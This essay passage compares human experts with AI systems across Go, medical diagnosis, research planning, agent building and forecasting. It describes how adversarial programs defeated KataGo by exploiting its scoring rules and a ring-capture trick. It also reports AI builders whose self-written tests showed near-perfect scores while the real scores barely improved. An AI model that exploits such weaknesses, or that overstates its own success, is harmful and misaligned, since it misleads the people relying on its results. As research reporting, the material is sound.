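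The researchers' first attack on KataGo, a Go program, depended on the scoring rules. When people play Go, they usually agree at the end which stones are hopelessly trapped and remove them. The computer rules KataGo used count every stone still on the board. The attacker left a few trapped stones in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed too, which ended the game. The attacker won because those stones kept the territory from counting for KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games this way when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. KataGo's developers had trained it under these rules, so the wins were legal, but the attacker would have lost under the usual human convention.

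Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 percent of games when KataGo used far more computation, 10 million steps of search per move. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. One of the researchers, the amateur player Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games with it.

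KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so no single ranking of the three can predict who will win.

Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. In 2024 a team including Tom Tseng, one of the same researchers, tested three defenses: more training on positions of this kind, repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. KataGo and similar programs still beat the best humans in ordinary games.

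Chess organizers faced a similar worry in 2001, when a critic asked what would stop Kramnik from finding hundreds of games that beat Fritz and repeating eight of them. Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reproduces their reply that the Fritz team could choose a different opening each time, so the trick might work once. Deep Blue was even harder to rehearse against because it sometimes played differently from the same position, as its developers explain in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. But changing the opening protects only against memorized games, and the ring in Go can arise from many different sequences of moves.

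### When there is no opponent

A radiologist looking for a tumor has no opponent who can study her methods. Preparation still matters in diagnosis, lending and sentencing, because both experts and algorithms learn from past cases, but they seldom prepare for a particular opponent. Rankings are also simpler. If a doctor diagnoses more of the same patients correctly than a rule does, and the rule diagnoses more of them correctly than a student does, the doctor must also beat the student, so the circle of winners seen in Go can't occur.

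A test with only a few loan applicants is as unreliable as a short chess match. Giving both sides the same applicants, somewhat like dealing mirrored hands in a card game, keeps either from doing better just by getting easier cases. Luck still affects the results, because a sensible loan can fail when the borrower falls ill.

Time limits also matter, both in chess and in other tests of experts against algorithms. In the fourth game against Deep Blue, Kasparov was short of time when he simplified into an ending that looked winning, and he only drew. Emergency doctors have to decide quickly, so a test of emergency diagnosis should have a time limit. But a test should not give a judge 30 seconds to predict reoffending if the judge would normally have a week to prepare a sentence, unless the researchers want to measure speed.

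The interface also affects who wins. If a program gets the original file of a scan and the radiologist sees only a compressed copy, the radiologist may lose partly because of the display, like the fighter pilot.

Lending comes closest to having an opponent, because applicants can learn what a formula rewards. If a bank's formula gives points for a low credit card balance, people can borrow from a relative, pay off the card a week before applying and run the balance up again afterward. Like KataGo, a formula that treats every applicant the same way can be beaten by the same trick until somebody changes the formula. A loan officer might notice the sudden payment and ask about it, but some applicants are good at winning over loan officers.

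Defendants have less room for this in sentencing. They can't change their age or past convictions, so a score that uses only those facts is hard to manipulate. A score that also depends on what defendants say about their drinking or their friends is easier to influence, especially once lawyers have seen it often enough to know which answers affect it.

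## Does the expert's wider knowledge still count against general-purpose AI models?

Meehl's equation failed on the professor with the broken leg because it had no term for broken legs. Every short rule has this limit, but a general-purpose AI model is trained on text about broken legs and most other things people write about. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a hospital patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. An AI model given the patient's records correctly suggested a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart but has no entry in the Wells score for lung clots.

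An expert who competes with such a model can't count on knowing more about the field. Any advantage has to come from somewhere else.

### What is left to the expert

An expert may still have an advantage over a general-purpose model because she notices things nobody has recorded. A doctor can see that a patient is gray and sweating, but a text-based model gets that information only if someone types it. However, some of what doctors knew and the older rules left out was already in the patient's chart. In Alur and colleagues' study of internal bleeding, the emergency doctors may have beaten the nine-item score partly by asking about blood thinners, and a model given the medication list would have that information too.

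Fortune (2025) reports Microsoft's view that doctors also have to build trust with patients and their families, which AI is not set up to do. Trust can affect accuracy, because a patient may tell a trusted doctor about drinking he left off a form.

Local knowledge may also give experts an advantage. A doctor may know that her hospital's scanner is booked until Monday, or that a certain colleague describes every patient as "comfortable". Nobody publishes such facts, so models don't learn them in training, though someone could give them to a model.

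An expert may also know better what the decision is meant to achieve. Suppose an operation cures 90 percent of patients but damages the voice of 10 percent, while a drug cures 70 percent and has no side effects. Per 100 patients, the operation cures 20 more but damages 10 voices, so it is the better choice unless a damaged voice is more than twice as bad as staying ill, as it might be for a singer. A scan doesn't show how much a patient's voice matters to them, but the patient can tell either a doctor or a model if asked.

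Finally, a doctor is accountable for her decisions. She can lose her license, and a patient can demand an explanation from her. This may be a good reason to let her decide, but it doesn't make her more accurate.

### Microsoft's step-by-step diagnoses

The best-known contest between doctors and a general-purpose model tested diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint by Microsoft researchers, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview.

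1. The doctor or AI system reads a short summary of the case.
2. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case report and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If the report doesn't contain the result of a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because a missing result would be a hint that the test was irrelevant.
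4. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

This is more realistic than handing over a finished file, because deciding what to ask is part of the job. Holt complained decades ago that tests of clinicians left this part out. The test also tracks costs, counting $300 for each doctor's visit and an estimated US price for each medical test.

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

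DoNews describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO, using GPT-5 for all five roles, linked the gums and teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and proposed scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed. GPT-5 presumably had the relevant knowledge in both attempts, so the first failed because it lacked a method for applying it. In the 2025 preprint, the five roles raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

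The 21 British and American physicians in that preprint, who had a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 20 percent of their cases correctly at an average cost of $2,963 per case. One version of MAI-DxO reached 80 percent and cost about a fifth less per case. That works out to about $14,800 in visits and tests per correct diagnosis for the physicians and about $3,000 for this version of the system. The most accurate version reached 85.5 percent but cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians did. These figures don't account for the pain or risk that tests can cause patients.

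### What the doctors had to do without

The physicians had no access to textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that such conditions remove the complexity of real practice. In Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) had already acknowledged that doctors might normally use all three, and explained that the restrictions allowed a fair comparison with raw human performance.

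Testing doctors without reference books is fair if the question is what they can do from memory. But a language model has absorbed much of what is in the textbooks, so taking the books away makes the background knowledge of doctor and model less equal. A hospital deciding whom to rely on also needs to know how well doctors do with their books.

The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 partly addressed the objection by also testing physicians who could use references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on the complex cases, MAI-DxO scored 83 percent, physicians with textbooks and online references 36 percent, and physicians without them 22 percent. The references therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap between the system and unaided physicians. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the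 system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. A version of the system designed to save money scored 81 percent on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

A lead of 47 points is far larger than anything in the older literature, where algorithms typically won by a few points or tied. Some of the lead comes from the choice of physicians. They were generalists working alone, and a generalist who suspected a rare disease would normally refer the patient to a specialist. MAI-DxO also used something like a panel discussion, although all five members were the same model.

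The 1982 test of INTERNIST-1 suggests that prepared specialists could come much closer to MAI-DxO than generalists did. In that test, the physicians who discussed difficult hospital cases in print found 81 percent of the diagnoses. This figure isn't directly comparable with MAI-DxO's 83 percent, because the physicians had time to prepare and didn't have to work out which tests to order.

The complex cases are also published, so their solutions may be in a model's training data. The 2025 preprint guarded against this by keeping 56 of the newest cases separate, and the physicians worked on those. But newer models are trained on newer text, which may include the solutions to those cases.

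Nearly all the journal's patients have something unusual, so anyone quick to suspect a rare disease has an advantage. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients with weak legs has scurvy. A system that recognizes that patient but also wrongly suspects scurvy in 2 percent of the others would order about 20 needless tests to find one case. Those false alarms wouldn't show up in a collection without ordinary patients. The emergency cases are a better guide, and the lead there was 33 points.

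Microsoft's arrangement of roles explains only part of the system's accuracy. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that accuracy depends heavily on the underlying model and that the arrangement adds little in emergency cases. This hardly matters when comparing experts with algorithms, since a model that does well without the arrangement is still an algorithm competing with the expert.

Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. This would be the first test of MAI-DxO in which the doctors could notice something that isn't in a case report.

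### Emergency patients and the choice of treatment

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess had already tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, on real patient records. They asked o1 and physicians for a second opinion on 76 randomly selected emergency room cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that o1's diagnosis was correct or close in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians.

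The case data were much more equal here than in most of the older medical studies, because both sides worked from the records and neither could examine the patient. But the difference was only about nine patients, so much of it may be luck. The records also contained what nurses and doctors had noticed and chosen to write down, so the model depended on experts much as Einhorn's formulas did.

Doctors' work goes beyond diagnosis, but there is little evidence that they are better than AI models at weighing treatments. In the Harvard study, the model did better than the physicians it was compared with in all six experiments, some of which tested decisions about what to do next. Google's medical system AMIE has also done well against primary care doctors at planning treatment in simulated visits, although the doctors had to question actors through an unfamiliar text chat. Graders in tests like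 these score written plans, so doctors get little credit for finding out what a particular patient can tolerate.

There is better evidence that language models handle uncertainty poorly. A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, as summarized by M3 Global Research, found that the models tend to settle on one diagnosis too early when several are still possible. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

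This weakness can lead to a bad treatment decision without affecting the diagnosis score. Suppose a patient has a 60 percent chance of having disease A and a 40 percent chance of having disease B. A drug does 10 units of good in patients with A and 20 units of harm in patients with B. Its expected effect is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a doctor who judges the odds correctly withholds the drug and orders another test. A model that assigns A a probability of 90 percent calculates an expected effect of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and recommends the drug. The doctor and the model get the same diagnosis score because both name A as the most likely disease.

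It is unclear how long this weakness will last. To counter it, MAI-DxO has one of its five simulated doctors argue against the leading diagnosis, and results for models tested in early 2026 may not hold for their successors.

### Planning experiments with the same computer

In medical contests, experts and algorithms usually have different tools. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave the two sides more equal tools in a test of how well people and AI models plan experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model and modeling human preferences.

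In each attempt, a person or a model played the researcher, who described experiments in words and interpreted the results. A separate AI coding assistant, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code without being told whether the researcher was human. Each researcher had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to use within 120 hours. The researcher saw a practice score for each solution, but the final score came from hidden data.

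Jaffe and Sherburn express the results as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (chip time the expert needs to reach a score) / (chip time the model needs to reach the same score)

The model's multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the final score of whichever side did worse, divided by the time the model took to reach that score. If the expert's best solution took the full 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model did worse, reaching its final score at 40 hours, and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

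The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would match an expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17 hours. Opus 4.8, an older model, reached 0.84, which was not clearly different from the experts. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, reached 0.03. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, so a comparison with experts in this field can quickly go out of date.

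Some of the remaining inequalities favored the experts. At least two people attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best human attempt but averaged six attempts by each model. They also paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the subject beforehand. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so the money spent on one expert attempt would have covered about 32 by the model.

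Other inequalities favored the models. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, as many researchers now do at work. A model could also run for all 120 hours without rest, while the experts' average cost covers at most about 76 hours of work at the study's rate of $119 an hour. Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models, so its lead may be partly luck, although the steady improvement from one model to the next makes it unlikely that luck explains much.

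The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest ones began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run. If it varied by half a point, they ignored a later improvement of 0.3. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, seldom repeated a run. It also tended to bundle several runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Neither the people nor the models were especially original. An AI reviewer found no component in any of their solutions that was new to the research literature.

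In another experiment relevant to knowledge of aims, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the practice scores in four tasks and described the goal without saying how they would measure success. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and no expert attempted the vaguer versions, so we don't know how much their results would have worsened. If experts' results had worsened less than the model's, they would still have had an advantage over it in research where nobody supplies a score, which is most research. The test also did not involve choosing a problem worth solving.

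### Two people and an agent

In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the task is to build an AI agent, a program that carries out a job with some independence, for a business. Part of the task is to find out what the customer wants. A language model plays the customer, giving a broad description at first and details only when the builder asks. Srivastava and colleagues then test the finished agent on new data.

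Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, and an AI builder running on Opus 4.8 made three attempts. The table gives average scores.

| What the finished agent has to do | People | AI builder |
|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices against contracts | 99% | 72% |
| Turn recorded customer calls into structured notes | 60% | 64% |
| Find policy violations in documents | 54% | 35% |
| Make slides from a rough brief | 54% | 70% |
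| Handle airline bookings and refunds | 62% | 61% |
| Answer questions about customer records | 60% | 65% |
| Help bank customers | 15% | 9% |

The people did better on four tasks and the AI builder on three. Over all seven, the people averaged 58 percent and the AI builder 54 percent, but without the invoice task both averaged 51 percent. The AI builder's three invoice scores varied so much that one attempt must have gone badly wrong while the other two came close to the people's scores. The better of the two people beat the AI builder's average in six of the seven tasks, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the two to hire.

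The people could use an AI coding assistant that also ran on Opus 4.8, so the comparison between them and the model alone measures what a person added. People seem to have added little on average, apart from reliability on the invoices, though with two people per task the true figure could easily be higher or lower. Other conditions were only roughly equal. People had a flexible four-hour limit and the AI builder had a fixed three-hour limit. Srivastava and colleagues also counted only the AI's successful builds, which hides the times it delivered nothing usable.

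People were better at asking questions. They got 83 percent of the relevant requirements out of the simulated customer, compared with 59 percent for Opus 4.8 and 65 percent for Opus 5.0, the best model in the study. An experienced builder may know that companies have unwritten exceptions to their refund policies and ask about them. Across the models, attempts that uncovered more requirements also scored higher, but this was mostly because stronger models did better at both. So better questions might not have raised the AI builder's scores much.

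The models also had trouble telling whether they had done what the customer wanted. They wrote their own tests, and about two-thirds of the attempts soon scored nearly perfectly on them. In the Opus 4.8 attempts that Srivastava and colleagues examined, the score on the model's own tests rose by an average of 17 points as it made changes, while the real score rose by 3.

Opus 4.8 was no longer the strongest model when the study appeared. With the same setup, Opus 5.0 scored 56 percent on the benchmark's main measure, which counts the worst of three attempts, compared with 40 percent for Opus 4.8. Opus 5.0 might well have beaten the people in the study.

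### Forecasting questions

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of memorized answers, because nobody knows the outcome when the forecasts are due. They also leave little room for side information, since the questions usually concern public events and both sides can read the same news.

The strongest human opponents are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 they were still ahead on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their average squared error was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model. These are roughly the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 72 percent and 68 percent, respectively. Based on the models' rate of improvement, the institute expected them to catch up around November 2026, so the superforecasters' lead may already be gone.

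The 2025 comparison was still imperfect, because the superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024 and most of the newer models had answered different ones. The institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. The human score was also based on the median of many people's forecasts, and a typical superforecaster working alone would probably have scored worse. The best models may therefore have caught up with individual experts well before catching up with the group.
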